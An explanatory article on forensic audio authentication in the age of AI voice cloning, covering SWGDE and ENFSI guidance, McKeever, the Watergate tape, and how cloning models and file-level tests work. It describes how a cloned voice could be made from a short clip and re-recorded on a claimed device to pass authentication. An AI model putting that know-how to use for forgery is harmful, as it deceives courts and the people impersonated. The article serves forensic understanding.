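# Forensic audio authentication and AI voice cloning: what the established methods can and cannot show

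## What does it mean to authenticate a recording, and what does voice cloning change?

Forensic audio authentication tests whether a recording was made the way somebody claims. Courts and police use it when one side relies on a recording and the other disputes it. The work began with magnetic tape, which examiners checked for physical cuts and for the marks a recorder leaves when it stops and starts. With digital files, they look at the file's structure, the shape of the sound wave, the spread of frequencies and the background noise. The usual suspicion was that somebody had cut or rearranged a real recording, or passed off a copy as the original. Voice cloning, in which a generative model imitates a particular person's speech, also makes it possible to forge a recording of words that the person never spoke.

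A dispute before the Delhi High Court in the autumn of 2026 raised this possibility. The real estate company BPTP alleged that a man named Nitin Naresh had made an apparent extortion call to one of its representatives, and it gave the judge a recording of about 12 minutes. Naresh denied that the conversation had taken place. *Delhi HC orders CBIs CFSL to examine disputed audio in BPTP case* (webindia123, 2026) reports that he told the court the recording could be a cloned and modulated version of his voice and asked for a forensic examination. The court made no finding either way. *AI-Generated Voice Claim* (Thapliyal, 2026) reports that it sent the matter to India's Central Forensic Science Laboratory. The laboratory was to receive a sealed copy, the original recording and the device that allegedly made it, and to determine the recording's hash, a short number that is computed from a file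 and changes if any bit of the file changes.

### Four questions about one recording

"Is it real?" is too loose a question for a laboratory. It covers at least four narrower ones, and the answer to one often says little about the others:

1. Integrity: is the file unchanged since somebody collected it?
2. Editing: is it an original, unedited recording?
3. Speaker: whose voice is it?
4. Origin: did a human produce the speech?

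Integrity is the easiest property to establish and the easiest to overrate. SWGIT's *Best Practices for Maintaining the Integrity of Digital Images and Digital Video*, guidance from an American working group on forensic imaging, defines it as completeness from the moment of acquisition onward and warns that it "differs significantly from authentication". The guidance covers images and video, but the distinction also applies to audio. If the Delhi laboratory computes a file's hash in October and someone computes the same hash in March, the file has not changed in between. The match does not show whether the recording was altered or faked before October, because the hash of a fake is just as stable.

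The main American guidance on whether a recording has been edited is *Best Practices for Digital Audio Authentication*, from the Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), a body of forensic practitioners. It defines an original recording as "the first manifestation of sound in a recoverable stored format". A worked example at the end of the document shows that an original can omit most of a conversation. One party contends that a recording of a conversation is continuous, and the other that someone paused the recorder. The examiner concludes that the file is consistent with an original from an Olympus pocket recorder, and that the recorder paused about 2.7 seconds in. The file's time stamps show a 36-second session, of which the machine recorded 4 seconds.

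The question of who is speaking belongs to forensic speaker comparison, in which an expert compares the questioned recording (the one in dispute) with a reference recording known to be the alleged speaker's genuine speech. Whether a recording was edited is a separate question, as shown by a case about tapes said to implicate N Biren Singh, a former chief minister of the Indian state of Manipur. NDTV's *Forensic Report Shows Biren Singh Tapes Were Manipulated* describes the argument in India's Supreme Court. A university laboratory had found that a 48-minute clip was an edited, truncated part of a longer recording, and it could not settle who was speaking. After the petitioners produced a recording of two hours and 26 minutes, the government's lawyer cited a new report from the same laboratory and spoke of 41 alterations. The petitioners' lawyer answered with another laboratory's report, which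 he said had found a "93 per cent match" between the voices. Both lawyers could be right, because a heavily edited tape can still contain the real man's voice, so a voice match is no evidence that the tape is uncut.

The remaining question is origin, which hardly anyone needed to ask about until recently. Speaker comparison does not answer it. Examiners usually report a likelihood ratio (LR), which is how many times more probable the findings are if the same person speaks in both recordings than if two different people do. Both hypotheses assume that a human spoke. *Same Speaker, Not Human* (Malinka, Firc and colleagues, 2026) makes this point and reports a test with practising Czech examiners, in which some clones received same-speaker support. This is hardly surprising, since cloning systems aim to resemble the target and the comparison measures resemblance.

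### Two senses of "authentication"

Lawyers and examiners mean different things by "authentication." Legal authentication is what a court requires a party to show before it can put a recording in evidence. According to SWGDE, someone who took part in the events, or in recording them, generally affirms that the playback agrees with what they remember. This does not require laboratory analysis. SWGIT gives the example of a photograph of a gun on a table, which a person who was at the scene can authenticate by stating that it fairly shows the gun on the table.

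SWGDE defines an authentication examination as a scientific test of whether a recording is consistent with the account given of how it was made. Parties use one when a witness cannot make the legal showing or an opponent contests it. In Delhi, one side described a telephone call and the other denied that it had taken place, so memory could not settle the matter.

Under the scientific definition, an examiner tests a claim about the recording, and a more specific claim leaves more to test. An examiner can do almost nothing with "somebody recorded this somewhere". If the claim is "this phone recorded this call on this date", the examiner can make test recordings (exemplars) on the same phone or the same model and compare them with the questioned file. This is why the Delhi court's order to surrender the device matters. SWGDE allows three outcomes (consistent with an original, inconsistent with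 an original, inconclusive) and tells examiners to avoid language that implies certainty. "Consistent with an original" means that the tests found nothing against the claim, but it is easily mistaken for "genuine", which is a much stronger conclusion.

### What is in a recording

A little acoustics is necessary before the effect of cloning on these tests makes sense.

Sound is a rapid fluctuation of air pressure, and a microphone turns it into a fluctuating voltage. The waveform is the graph of that voltage against time. A hand clap appears as a tall spike that dies away in a fraction of a second.

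A digital recorder cannot store a continuous curve, so it measures the curve's height at regular instants, which is called sampling. The recorder in SWGDE's example takes 44,100 measurements a second. A file can hold frequencies only up to half its sampling rate, so a traditional telephone line, at 8,000 samples a second, loses everything above 4,000 hertz (Hz, cycles per second). Much of the difference between "s" and "f" lies above that limit, which is why people spell out their surnames on the phone.

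A spectrogram shows which frequencies are present at each moment. Time runs from left to right, frequency from bottom to top, and darker marks mean more energy. A rising whistle appears as a climbing line. Hum from Indian mains wiring, if the recorder picks it up, appears as a thin, level line at 50 Hz, below the speech.

Fundamental frequency is the rate at which the vocal folds open and close, and listeners hear it as pitch. In the Czech study, one speaker's reference recording averaged about 88 Hz, while a clone of the same speaker averaged about 114 Hz, between four and five semitones higher. Listeners can hear that difference, but people's pitch also rises that much when they raise their voices.

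Formants are the resonances of the throat and mouth, and they shift as the tongue and jaw move. A man's two lowest formants lie at very roughly 300 and 2,300 Hz when he says "ee", and around 700 and 1,100 Hz when he says "ah". If he sings both vowels on one note, the formants change but the fundamental frequency stays the same. Formant positions also depend on the size of the vocal tract, so they carry some information about the speaker as well as the vowel.

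Lossy compression makes files smaller by permanently discarding detail that listeners are unlikely to miss. The Olympus file in SWGDE's example has two channels of 44,100 samples a second, at 16 bits a sample. Uncompressed, that would take about 1.4 million bits a second, but the recorder stores 64,000, less than a twentieth. If somebody opens such a file in an editing program and saves it in compressed form again, the second compression adds to the losses from the first, and examiners can sometimes measure the combined effect.

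### How a voice clone is made

Synthetic speech is speech that a generative model produces, and a voice clone is synthetic speech that imitates a particular real person. Current systems generate new audio. They do not join snippets of the person's recordings, although many people imagine they do and some older synthesisers did. This difference matters a great deal for forensic work.

*Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026), from the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, describes a system that is a fair example of voice cloning, partly because anyone can download its models. Before any cloning, the developers train the model on more than five million hours of speech in ten languages, which teaches it to turn text into speech in very many voices. The reference clip is needed only to identify one voice among them, so it can be short.

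Cloning then takes three steps. First, the system turns the reference speech into a representation of the speaker. This can be a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that summarises how the voice sounds. Alternatively, the user supplies the clip with its transcript, and the model continues in the same manner, as if the two were the start of a longer passage. The Qwen team found that this second method better preserves prosody, the rhythm and melody of speech. *Confucius4-TTS* (2026) describes another design that keeps the clip as a sequence of audio codes and needs no transcript.

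Next, a language model takes the new text and predicts a sequence of acoustic tokens, much as a chatbot predicts words. Each token is an entry in a fixed codebook of sound fragments. One version of Qwen3-TTS uses sixteen tokens for every 80 milliseconds of speech, or 200 tokens per second. The first of the sixteen mainly encodes the content, and the other fifteen add finer acoustic detail.

Finally, a decoder turns the tokens into a waveform. In that version, a small neural network does this directly. Another version first produces a mel-spectrogram, a spectrogram whose frequency scale follows human hearing, and then uses a vocoder, a network that generates a matching waveform. Either way, the software computes every sample in the file. The process involves no microphone or room, though the result may sound as if it were recorded with a microphone in a room. *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic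 Data Augmentation in Children's ASR* (2026) describes an earlier system, VALL-E, as carrying over the speaker's emotion and surroundings from a short prompt.

The procedure described so far is text-to-speech, in which a model generates speech from written text. In voice conversion, an impostor speaks the words and the system converts that speech into the target's voice. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, describes one such method, retrieval-based voice conversion, as open source and available through easy-to-use tools. Conversion makes the question of origin a little less clear, because a human did speak, with human timing and hesitation. But the waveform still comes from a model and the target never said the words, so converted speech counts as synthetic here.

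A partial clone is a genuine recording in which synthetic speech replaces one passage. Malinka and colleagues made theirs by replacing one sentence in four. Replacing one sentence can be enough to turn a denial into an admission, for example by dropping "never" from "I never asked him for money."

Cloning a voice takes little recorded speech. The Qwen team advertises cloning from three seconds, and the children's speech paper gives a range of 3 to 10 seconds for modern systems. These are the lengths a system will accept, and quality improves with somewhat more. *Alania-2* (2026), a paper on a Turkish system, measured this with four speakers. The score for similarity to the target voice rose from 0.56 with 5 seconds of reference speech to between 0.64 and 0.67 with 20 to 30 seconds, the length the paper recommends. The model broke down with longer references, and at two minutes a speech recogniser's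 transcript of the output was almost entirely wrong. Noise did more harm than a short reference. With background noise only 12 decibels below the speech, the model skipped between 29 and 49 per cent of the words. This is one system and a small test, but it suggests that a forger gains more from a clean half-minute than from an hour of bad phone audio. A voicemail greeting or a clip on social media may well be enough.

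The forger does not need special equipment either. *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) describes a cloning model that runs in real time on a laptop or smartphone and handles audio at 44,100 samples a second, the same rate as the recorder in SWGDE's example. Clark and colleagues have also released their model.

### The assumption that cloning breaks

Edit detection looks for signs that a real recording has been altered. SWGDE's list of tests includes a search for butt splices, where two pieces of audio meet without smoothing and the waveform jumps abruptly from one sample to the next. Another test tracks the mains hum, which should be continuous if the recorder ran without stopping. Others look for signs of repeated compression. Each test relies on a property that an untouched recording would have throughout and an edit would disturb.

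A decoder generates a fully synthetic file from beginning to end, so there is no join for a splice test to find, and a clone straight out of the software can be expected to pass. A partial clone is set within a genuine recording, with a join at each end of the false passage that the older tests can look for. Suppose the Delhi laboratory found no trace of editing. That finding would be about as probable if a model had generated the whole call as if the call had taken place and nobody had altered the recording. The likelihood ratio between those two accounts would be close to 1, so the finding would be worth almost nothing as evidence for either over the other, however carefully the laboratory had done the work.

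SWGDE's definition of an original, read literally, includes a clone, because the file that the decoder writes is the first stored form of that sound. Its definition of the examination still puts clones within the examiner's task, because a file from a text-to-speech program is not consistent with the claim that a phone recorded a call. However, none of the analyses listed in the 2018 version of the guidance tests specifically for synthetic origin.

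Some of the listed tests may catch a clone indirectly. If a forger generates a file on a laptop and says that a phone recorded it, the file's internal structure may not match exemplars from that phone, which is probably the best reason to want the phone. But a forger who has the phone can re-record the clone by playing it aloud, or down a telephone line, and letting the phone record it. The resulting file is an unedited original from that phone, and its hash will match at every later check, even though the alleged speaker never said the words.

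## What do the forensic standards require?

The guidance a laboratory would follow in the Delhi case grew out of disputes about magnetic tape. In 1958 an American judge listed the conditions for admitting a recording as evidence, and in the winter of 1973–74 six technical experts worked out much of the laboratory method. Later committees adapted that work to digital files, but they still focused on whether somebody had tampered with a recording of a real conversation.

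### The conditions in *McKeever*

In *United States v. McKeever* (1958), tried in the federal court for the Southern District of New York, agents of a longshoremen's union were accused of extorting a company whose principals included the brothers Jack and George Ball. After the indictment, McKeever or someone acting for him taped conversations with both men. When George Ball testified for the prosecution, the defence asked to play one of the tapes to the jury to show that he had earlier told a different story.

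Ball first listened to the tape through earphones, so that the jury heard nothing. He recognised McKeever's voice and, in the background, his brother's. He did not recognise his own, and he could not say whether the tape held the whole conversation. Judge Herlands thought this too little and ordered a further hearing without the jury. Anyone who offers a recording, he wrote, must show that:

1. the device was capable of recording the conversation;
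2. the operator was competent to use it;
3. the recording is authentic and correct;
4. nobody has changed it, added to it or deleted from it;
5. somebody has preserved it, in a manner the court can be shown;
6. the speakers are who the party says they are;
7. the conversation was voluntary and in good faith, without any inducement.

Forensic acousticians now call these the "Seven Tenets of Audio Authenticity", according to Acoustics Today (2015). Not all seven concern authenticity, since a tape of a coerced conversation can be authentic. The list covers integrity, editing and the identity of the speakers. It has no separate condition that a human spoke, and in 1958 there was no reason for one. A court could consider that question under "authentic and correct", but the other conditions would not help decide it. Ball identified McKeever by ear, and a good voice clone might have led him to the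 same identification.

Herlands wrote that the party offering the tape need not give a highly technical account of the equipment, but he insisted on some foundation because nobody can cross-examine a recording. An appeals court reversed the judgment in 1959 on other grounds, and the conditions survived as an influential checklist, though not as a national rule. The federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit adopted them in 1974. In *United States v. Biggins* (1977), the Fifth Circuit neither adopted nor rejected the test as a whole, but thought courts could fairly impose some of its requirements.

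### The gap in the Watergate tape

*McKeever* set out what parties had to prove but not how a laboratory might help them prove it. Much of the answer came from the investigation of President Nixon. Nixon met his aide H. R. Haldeman on 20 June 1972, three days after the Watergate break-in. The White House's *President Richard Nixon's Daily Diary* (1972) puts the meeting between 11:26 a.m. and 12:45 p.m. The tape of the meeting has about 18.5 minutes of buzzing in place of speech.

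The Audio Engineering Society (AES), the professional body for sound engineers, recounts the case in *"Watergate" and Forensic Audio Engineering*. In November 1973 the federal district court in Washington asked six experts how the erasure had happened and whether anyone could recover the speech. According to Acoustics Today, Chief Judge John Sirica had the special prosecutor and the president's lawyers nominate the six jointly. This made it hard for either side to dismiss them as the other's witnesses. Time's *A Telltale Tape Deepens Nixon's Dilemma* put the work at up to 300 man-days. The panel had the Uher 5000 recorder that Nixon's secretary, Rose Mary Woods, had used to transcribe the tapes, and a second White House Uher for comparison. It also had her lamp and typewriter, presumably because either might have caused the buzz.

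The panel's main technique was to "develop" the tape, which made its magnetic marks visible and measurable. When a Uher 5000 stops recording, its erase head leaves a characteristic mark. The experts found such marks inside the buzz and concluded that someone had erased and re-recorded the passage in at least five separate segments, and perhaps as many as nine. Each segment required someone to press the machine's keys by hand, whether or not that person also used the foot pedal. A single continuous operation, such as one slip of the hand or foot, therefore could not have produced the gap.

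They also checked the whole tape, a little over 1,800 feet, and found no splices. The buzz came from the power line and had a fundamental of 60 cycles a second and as many as forty harmonics. In three places the panel found a fragment of speech-like sound lasting less than a second, each exactly where the erase head had missed a bit of tape. The experts could not make out a word and knew of no technique that would recover any. The National Archives' *Archivist Accepts Watergate Tape Panel Recommendations* (2003) describes a later attempt that also failed. After two rounds of trials on specially erased test tapes, the Archivist decided against further testing.

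In its report of 15 January 1974, the panel matched its confidence to the evidence. The marks showed "conclusively" that more than one operation had made the gap. That particular Uher "probably" produced the buzz, and the erased portions "probably" contained speech. The tape was an original and not a copy "in so far as we have determined". The panel did not identify who was responsible in any of its seven conclusions.

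According to AES, the experts required the evidence from each method to agree with the others, and their report became the textbook of the new field. Modern guidance keeps that rule, along with the practice of testing the machine that supposedly made the recording. But it can't rely on the same physical evidence for digital recordings, because erase-head marks exist only on tape. A copy of a tape is also always slightly worse than the original, whereas SWGDE's *Best Practices for Forensic Audio* treats a bit-for-bit duplicate of a digital recording as equivalent to the original.

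### From tape to files

AES turned this work into two standards, which its *SC-03-12 meeting, Online, 2022-10* (2022) summarises. AES27 (1996) covers the safekeeping, transport, inspection, description and labelling of recordings, but expressly excludes the analysis of authenticity. AES43 (2000) gives a procedure for that analysis, but only for analogue tape.

AES's *SC-03-12 meeting, New York, 2005-10* (2005) lists a digital counterpart as proposed. In October 2022 the society's forensic audio group discussed deepfakes at length and decided to draft a position paper on them. A year later, AES's *SC-03-12 meeting, Online, 2023-10* (2023) records that there would be no such paper, though by then the group had a project on authenticating digital recordings. According to the AES minutes for May 2024, many members felt that a recent SWGDE paper had already covered that topic, and the group turned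 to helping very small laboratories meet ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for the competence of testing laboratories. By the autumn, according to AES's *SC-03-12 meeting, Online, 2024-10* (2024), the project concerned methodology in all of audio forensics.

Its current status is hard to establish. IAMT (2026), covering a later round of AES standards meetings, reports that the project tracker does not work and that the society has completed several standards since November 2024 but has been unable to post them.

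The working documents for digital files therefore come from elsewhere. IAFPA's *Guidance*, a page for members of the International Association for Forensic Phonetics and Acoustics who do casework, links to the SWGDE guidance introduced above and to the *Best Practice Manual for Digital Audio Authenticity Analysis* (FSA-BPM-002, 2022) from the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI). The manual covers technical procedures, hardware and software, quality principles, training, and methods of analysis, according to Fraunhofer IDMT's *European forensic experts have published for the first time a practical guide*. Fraunhofer IDMT employs one of the manual's main authors.

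Version 1.3 of the SWGDE document is dated September 2018, but it only added three references. The working group approved the text in 2016 after five years of drafting and has made only small edits since.

### The SWGDE procedure, step by step

SWGDE has the examiner start by questioning the person who submitted the recording. The examiner asks whether it is the original, who has held it, when, where and on what equipment it was made, and who was present. The power source may also matter, because a recorder plugged into the wall may pick up mains hum. The examiner also asks whether the device can receive files electronically, which is relevant to cloning because a phone that can receive files can contain a recording made elsewhere.

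Each answer commits the submitter to a claim that a test might contradict. But the conversation can also prejudice the examiner, and SWGDE asks for care with information that might bias the result. An examiner does better without hearing how certain one party is that the call is fake, though someone has to mention cloning or no one will test for it. The examiner must also decide whether an authentication examination can answer the question and, if it cannot, work with the submitter to change the request.

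The examiner next needs the original recording, and SWGDE's companion guidance on forensic audio ranks the ways of getting it. If the recording is on removable media, such as a memory card, the card should go to the laboratory. Otherwise the recorder itself is best, and each lower-ranked option leaves the examiner with less to work with.

| What the laboratory receives | What the examiner has to work with | What is missing |
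|---|---|---|
| The recorder | Native audio, metadata, time stamps, internal clock, settings, and the chance to make test recordings | Little |
| A forensic image of its storage | Native audio, metadata, time stamps, related files | Clock and physical settings |
| A forensic image of the file | Native audio, metadata, time stamps | Clock, settings and folder structure |
| An ordinary copy or email attachment | Audio that a hash can verify | Often the original time stamps |
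| An export in another format | The sound, perhaps in good quality | The original encoding and file format |

According to SWGDE, an export may still hold useful information but makes it impossible to analyze the original file format. SWGDE also says laboratories should never transfer a recording by playing it through a loudspeaker into a microphone, because this degrades the evidence. A forger who re-records a clone this way does so for that effect.

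The third step is to turn the parties' accounts into hypotheses and plan tests of them. SWGDE says only that this "may be useful", but everything later depends on it. In the example of the paused Olympus recorder, the two sides' accounts led to different predictions, and a test recording with a deliberate pause showed which was right. The Delhi parties disagree about something else, and an examiner there would need to consider at least three hypotheses, namely that the phone recorded a real call, that somebody edited a recording of a real call, or that a model generated the audio. SWGDE's tests are well suited to distinguishing the first two. The procedure allows an examiner to add the third but includes no test aimed at it.

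Before switching on the evidence device, the examiner must get permission and warn the owner that testing may alter it. Where possible, the examiner also copies the memory first.

The examiner begins the analysis by noting the file's technical characteristics and listening to the unprocessed recording several times, attending separately to the voices, the background and any odd noises. Global analyses then examine the recording as a whole for its file format and structure, average spectrum, traces of earlier compression, and mains hum. Local analyses examine particular moments, such as a jump in the waveform or a sudden drop in power. Most of these tests depend on comparison with exemplars from the same recorder, or from another of the same make and model.

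SWGDE requires examiners to carry out every applicable test available and not to rely on any single one. The methods must be scientifically valid and peer-reviewed, and the notes must record the criteria for the decision as well as the results. SWGDE also distinguishes observations, such as reading a recorder's name in a file header, from measurements, such as measuring a spectrum, and only measurements carry a measurement error.

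The examiner then checks the results against one another, which according to SWGDE increases confidence in the conclusion. This is true for edits, because someone who cuts a sentence out of a file may hide the join in the waveform but leave traces of a second compression, which another test may catch. It is much less true for clones. Suppose a forger plays a clone into the phone that supposedly made the recording, and nine tests come out "consistent". If each result was about as likely for a re-recorded clone as for a real call, each has a likelihood ratio near 1, and multiplying the nine ratios still gives a number near 1. More tests help only if at least one of them would probably have come out differently for a clone.

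The last step is the report, which should describe the evidence and its chain of custody, the analyses, and the data and reasoning behind the conclusion. The examiner gives one of SWGDE's three results, then lists any discontinuities and explains their causes, such as a pause or a voice-activated recorder switching off.

SWGDE bars examiners from claiming certainty, except about known alterations or deletions. An examiner can prove that a file was cut, but no number of passed tests can prove that it wasn't, because a better forgery might pass them too. The three results cover whether the findings fit an original recording, but not how well they would fit another explanation, such as voice cloning. A reader who sees "consistent with an original" therefore cannot tell whether the examiner ruled out a clone or never considered one.

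### How well laboratories do it

A laboratory can get wrong answers from a peer-reviewed method. Testing its examiners on recordings of known history can reveal such errors. Rhodes and colleagues at the Forensic Voice Centre in York describe this kind of testing in the IAFPA (2025) conference abstracts. They write that UK law already requires accreditation and compliance with the forensic regulator's code for most types of forensic science, and will probably require both for speech and audio.

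The best published test of authentication is a 2025 exercise, the first audio exercise in a series organised by ENFSI. Attila Fejes, of Hungary's Special Service for National Security, reports it in the abstracts of IAFPA (2026). Experts from 23 laboratories in 16 countries received recordings of Hungarian speakers. For the authenticity task, they had an unknown file and reference data for the mains frequency, so that they could compare any hum in the file with the grid's recorded frequency. Most found the point where somebody had tampered with the file.

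This is encouraging, but the abstract gives no figure beyond "the majority", which could mean anything from 12 laboratories, about half, to 22, nearly all. Fejes suggests that the unfamiliar language or the features of the file may have influenced the result, and he wants this investigated. A single tampered file also cannot show how often laboratories wrongly find tampering in an untouched file, the error that would hurt an honest party. The task also tested examiners on an edit, the kind of forgery their methods are meant to detect, and gave them reference data to help.

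There is less evidence from real cases. Honglin Cao and Danyang Li, whose work appears in the programme of IAFPA (2025), studied how Chinese courts used audio authentication evidence between 2016 and 2020. Judgments can show what courts do with an examiner's report but seldom whether the report was right, because a court rarely has independent knowledge of how the recording was made.

China also has a national specification for these examinations. *Technical specification for authenticity test of forensic science recording*, drafted by Li, Wang, Cao and colleagues, covers what to examine, which methods to use, the basis for judgment and how to express the opinion. A common text may reduce disagreement over wording, but it cannot settle disagreement over what a mark in a waveform means.

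### Synthetic speech in the guidance

SWGDE has not revised its audio authentication guidance to cover synthetic speech. Version 1.3 is still on its list of published documents, which has entries as late as July 2026. The same list includes newer guidance on other subjects, with a 2024 document on authenticating video and 2025 documents on authenticating images and enhancing audio.

Other American bodies have not filled the gap. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) hosts committees that develop forensic standards, including one on speaker recognition. The *Speaker Recognition Subcommittee* page lists standards on collecting speech and on the general landscape of the field, and a project on collecting datasets. Its resource on synthetic media is *Is this a Deepfake?*, described there as an introductory guide. The new international standard for forensic science, ISO 21043,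 applies to audio as to every other forensic discipline. Didier Meuwly of the Netherlands Forensic Institute explains in IAFPA's 2025 abstracts that it covers terms, recovery, analysis, interpretation and reporting. It can guide how an examiner reasons about a suspected clone, but it is too general to supply a test for one.

*Developing a forensic methodology for deepfake audio detection*, a July 2026 conference paper by Bartle, Boyle and colleagues at the Metropolitan Police's audio laboratory in London and the University of York, states that examiners still lacked an "established and validated framework" for dealing with suspected deepfakes. The researchers were building such a framework, so they may have had a motive to say that none existed. But the claim would be easy to refute by pointing to one, and the specialists at the conference were the people most likely to do so. The claim also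 implies that these examiners did not consider whatever the 2022 ENFSI manual offers on synthetic speech to be a validated way of dealing with suspected deepfakes.

"Established" and "validated" are separate requirements. A method is validated when somebody has measured how often it is right on recordings of known origin, under conditions like those of casework, and established when laboratories agree to use it. The field has mostly had proposals that meet neither requirement. *Towards an interpretation framework for forensic audio deepfake detection*, which Anna Bartle co-wrote with Finnian Kelly and others for the 2025 conference, is one such proposal.

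The London and York project aims at the first of these. The police made a large set of genuine and fake recordings, using commercial systems for both text-to-speech and voice conversion. One group adapts speaker comparison methods to cases with a reference recording of the alleged speaker. It examines vowels and consonants, pitch, voice quality, hesitations, pauses and breathing. A second group looks for properties of the signal that separate real from synthetic speech, such as its smoothness and how much its spectrum varies within a recording. Bartle and colleagues plan to combine both approaches with automatic detectors that the police are testing in-house. Before that, they intend to test the chosen features on recordings not used to choose them, but had not done so as of July 2026.

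## Can the file itself show that a recording came from a generative model?

A digital recorder writes its files in a particular way, and its microphone and circuits affect the audio data, though it leaves no erase-head marks like those on the Watergate tape. SWGDE's global analyses measure these effects across a whole file, and the examiner compares the results with those from exemplar recordings. When a clone is suspected, these tests can show that a file did not come from the phone that supposedly made it, and they occasionally find a label from a synthesis service, but they can hardly ever show that a person spoke.

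### What each test measures

An audio file consists of the sound and a container, which holds the information a player needs to play it, such as the sampling rate and the compression method. Many recorders also write their make and model there, along with the recording's start and stop times. Examiners look at the container with metadata software and then with a hex editor, a program that displays every byte of a file and its position. The order of the fields matters as well as their contents, because editing programs often rearrange, add and delete fields.

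How distinctive a phone's files are varies from app to app. In *Advanced forensic procedure for the authentication of audio recordings*, Park, Shim and colleagues studied 100 recordings made with the Voice Memos app on five iPhone models, all running iOS 14. Manipulated copies differed from the originals in their encoding parameters. The phone's temporary files also kept a distinctive trace of the original recording, from which an examiner may be able to recover it. These results cover one app on one version of iOS. An update can change how an app writes its files, so exemplars should come from the same software version as well as the same phone model.

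Two further tests use the sample values. Quantization is the rounding of each sample to one of a fixed set of levels, of which a 16-bit file has 65,536. If every sample in such a file is a multiple of 256, the sound uses at most 256 levels, the number available in an 8-bit recording, so the file probably came from an 8-bit original. *Quantization Level for Forensic Media Authentication*, a paper by Catalin Grigoras and Jeff Smith, gives five ways to find the native quantization level, including computing the greatest common divisor of the samples.

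Direct current (DC) offset is a slight shift of the whole waveform away from zero, caused by a microphone or circuit adding a constant voltage. One recorder's samples might average 12 instead of 0. If the average drops to 3 for one passage, that passage may have come from another machine. But the offset can also change with the settings, the location or the microphone, and SWGDE warns that the overall average is typically not enough for a conclusion.

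The long-term average spectrum shows how much energy a recording has at each frequency, averaged over its whole length. The sampling rate limits the highest frequency a file can contain, and the encoder often sets a lower limit, so the spectra of exemplars made with the same settings should drop off at about the same frequency. If a file with 44,100 samples a second has no energy above 4,000 Hz, the sound probably passed through a telephone line before it was saved.

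### How a cut shows in compressed audio

The last whole-file test looks for traces of lossy compression, such as MP3. An MP3 encoder codes the sound in blocks of 576 samples, with some overlap, and converts each block into 576 coefficients that give the strength of narrow frequency bands. Examiners name the test after the final step of this conversion, the modified discrete cosine transform (MDCT). After the conversion, the encoder rounds the coefficients so coarsely that many become zero.

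Decoding the file produces ordinary samples with no visible blocks. But if an examiner repeats the conversion and starts each block exactly where the encoder did, the zeros reappear. Starting one sample too early or too late hides them. Korycki (2014) demonstrates this for AAC, a newer format, in *Detection of Montage in Lossy Compressed Digital Audio Recordings*. So a program can try all 576 possible starting points and keep the one that leaves the fewest active coefficients. In an uncut recording, the best starting point stays the same throughout.

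Suppose somebody decodes an MP3 and removes 1,000 samples, about 23 milliseconds of sound. That is one whole block of 576 samples plus another 424. Removing the whole block does not affect the grid, but removing the other 424 samples shifts every later block boundary earlier by that amount. If the best starting point was 0 before the cut, it is 576 − 424 = 152 after it, and the jump shows where the cut is.

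The size of the shift depends on the format. *Method to Detect AAC Audio Forgery* gives AAC's usual block as 1,024 samples, so the same cut would shift an AAC grid by the full 1,000 samples. A cut of exactly ten AAC blocks leaves the grid aligned, but Korycki still found a trace of such a cut because neighbouring blocks overlap.

Korycki tested the method on 315 deletions of up to a second each, in 15 pieces of music chosen to resemble noisy forensic recordings. Adding a check on the largest coefficient counts sharply reduced the false alarms. The results might differ for speech. More seriously, the method works only if nobody compressed the audio again after editing it, and most people who edit a phone recording will save it in a compressed format.

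If a file may have been compressed twice, the examiner can look for signs of double rounding. For example, if the first encoder rounds a coefficient to multiples of 5, it leaves only 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 and so on. If the second encoder then rounds to even numbers, these become 0, 4 or 6, 10, 14 or 16, and 20, so values such as 2, 8, 12 and 18 hardly occur. A single compression to even numbers would not leave these gaps. The pattern is clear when the second compression is finer than the first and the two block grids line up, but a coarser second compression tends to erase it.

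### The Olympus file

SWGDE's worked example applies these tests to one small file, which the laboratory receives on a CD. One party alleges that the Olympus recorder was paused and wants the court to exclude the recording.

The examiner hashes the CD, makes two exact images of it, archives one and works from the other. The disc holds a 39.6-kilobyte Windows Media Audio (WMA) file that plays for four and a half seconds. Near the start of the file, the hex editor shows the word OLYMPUS and the model number WS321M. Two strings of digits follow, 121113112607 and 121113112643, which give the date and the start and stop times, 11:26:07 and 11:26:43. A third string, 000004, gives the length of the recording in seconds. Since 36 seconds passed between start and stop and only 4 were recorded, the recording was paused for 32 seconds.

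The waveform, the spectrogram and a plot of the signal's power all show a disturbance about 2.7 seconds into the recording. To find out what a pause looks like on this model of recorder, the examiner makes three test recordings on the laboratory's own WS-321M, one continuous, one with a pause and one with a stop. The header of the paused recording has the same layout as the questioned file's and shows 31 seconds of sound in a 41-second session. Restarting after the pause also produces the same kind of disturbance.

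The examiner also needs to know what an edit would look like, so he or she opens a copy of the questioned file in the editing program Adobe Audition, removes a portion and saves the result as a new WMA file:

| | Questioned file | Paused exemplar | Copy re-saved in Audition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker and model in header | Olympus, WS321M | Olympus, WS321M | None; Adobe Audition instead |
| Recorder's start and stop times | Present | Present | Absent |
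| Compression method | Windows Media Audio 8 | Windows Media Audio 8 | Windows Media Audio 9.2 |
| Playing time | 4.5 seconds | 31.1 seconds | 4.3 seconds |
| File size | 39.6 KB | 251 KB | 43.1 KB |

The Audition copy plays for less time than the file it came from but takes up more space, partly because its header is more than three times as long. The copy retains no trace of the Olympus. Every test of the questioned file gives a result "consistent" with an original from a WS-321M, except the mains hum test, which does not apply because the file has no hum.

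The example explains the procedure well but does not show how often the procedure is right. The questioned file and the paused exemplar have the same date and start times about an hour and a half apart, so someone evidently staged both. SWGDE notes that the complete loss of the recorder's header is specific to Olympus WMA files. The example also does not include a voice clone, and how well the same tests would work on one depends on how the clone reached the laboratory.

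### A clone exported from a synthesis service

The tests work best when someone takes a file straight from a synthesis service and claims that a recorder made it. Spring's programmer documentation, *ElevenLabs Text-to-Speech (TTS)*, lists the output formats of one large service, including MP3, uncompressed audio, two telephone formats and Opus, which is common in internet calls. The iPhone's Voice Memos app writes AAC or Apple's lossless format, and the Olympus writes WMA with its own name in the header. An MP3 exported from the service therefore cannot be an original file from either device.

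Someone could convert the export to the right format, but the conversion program would write the header, as Audition did in the Olympus example. If the export was an MP3, the conversion would also be a second lossy compression.

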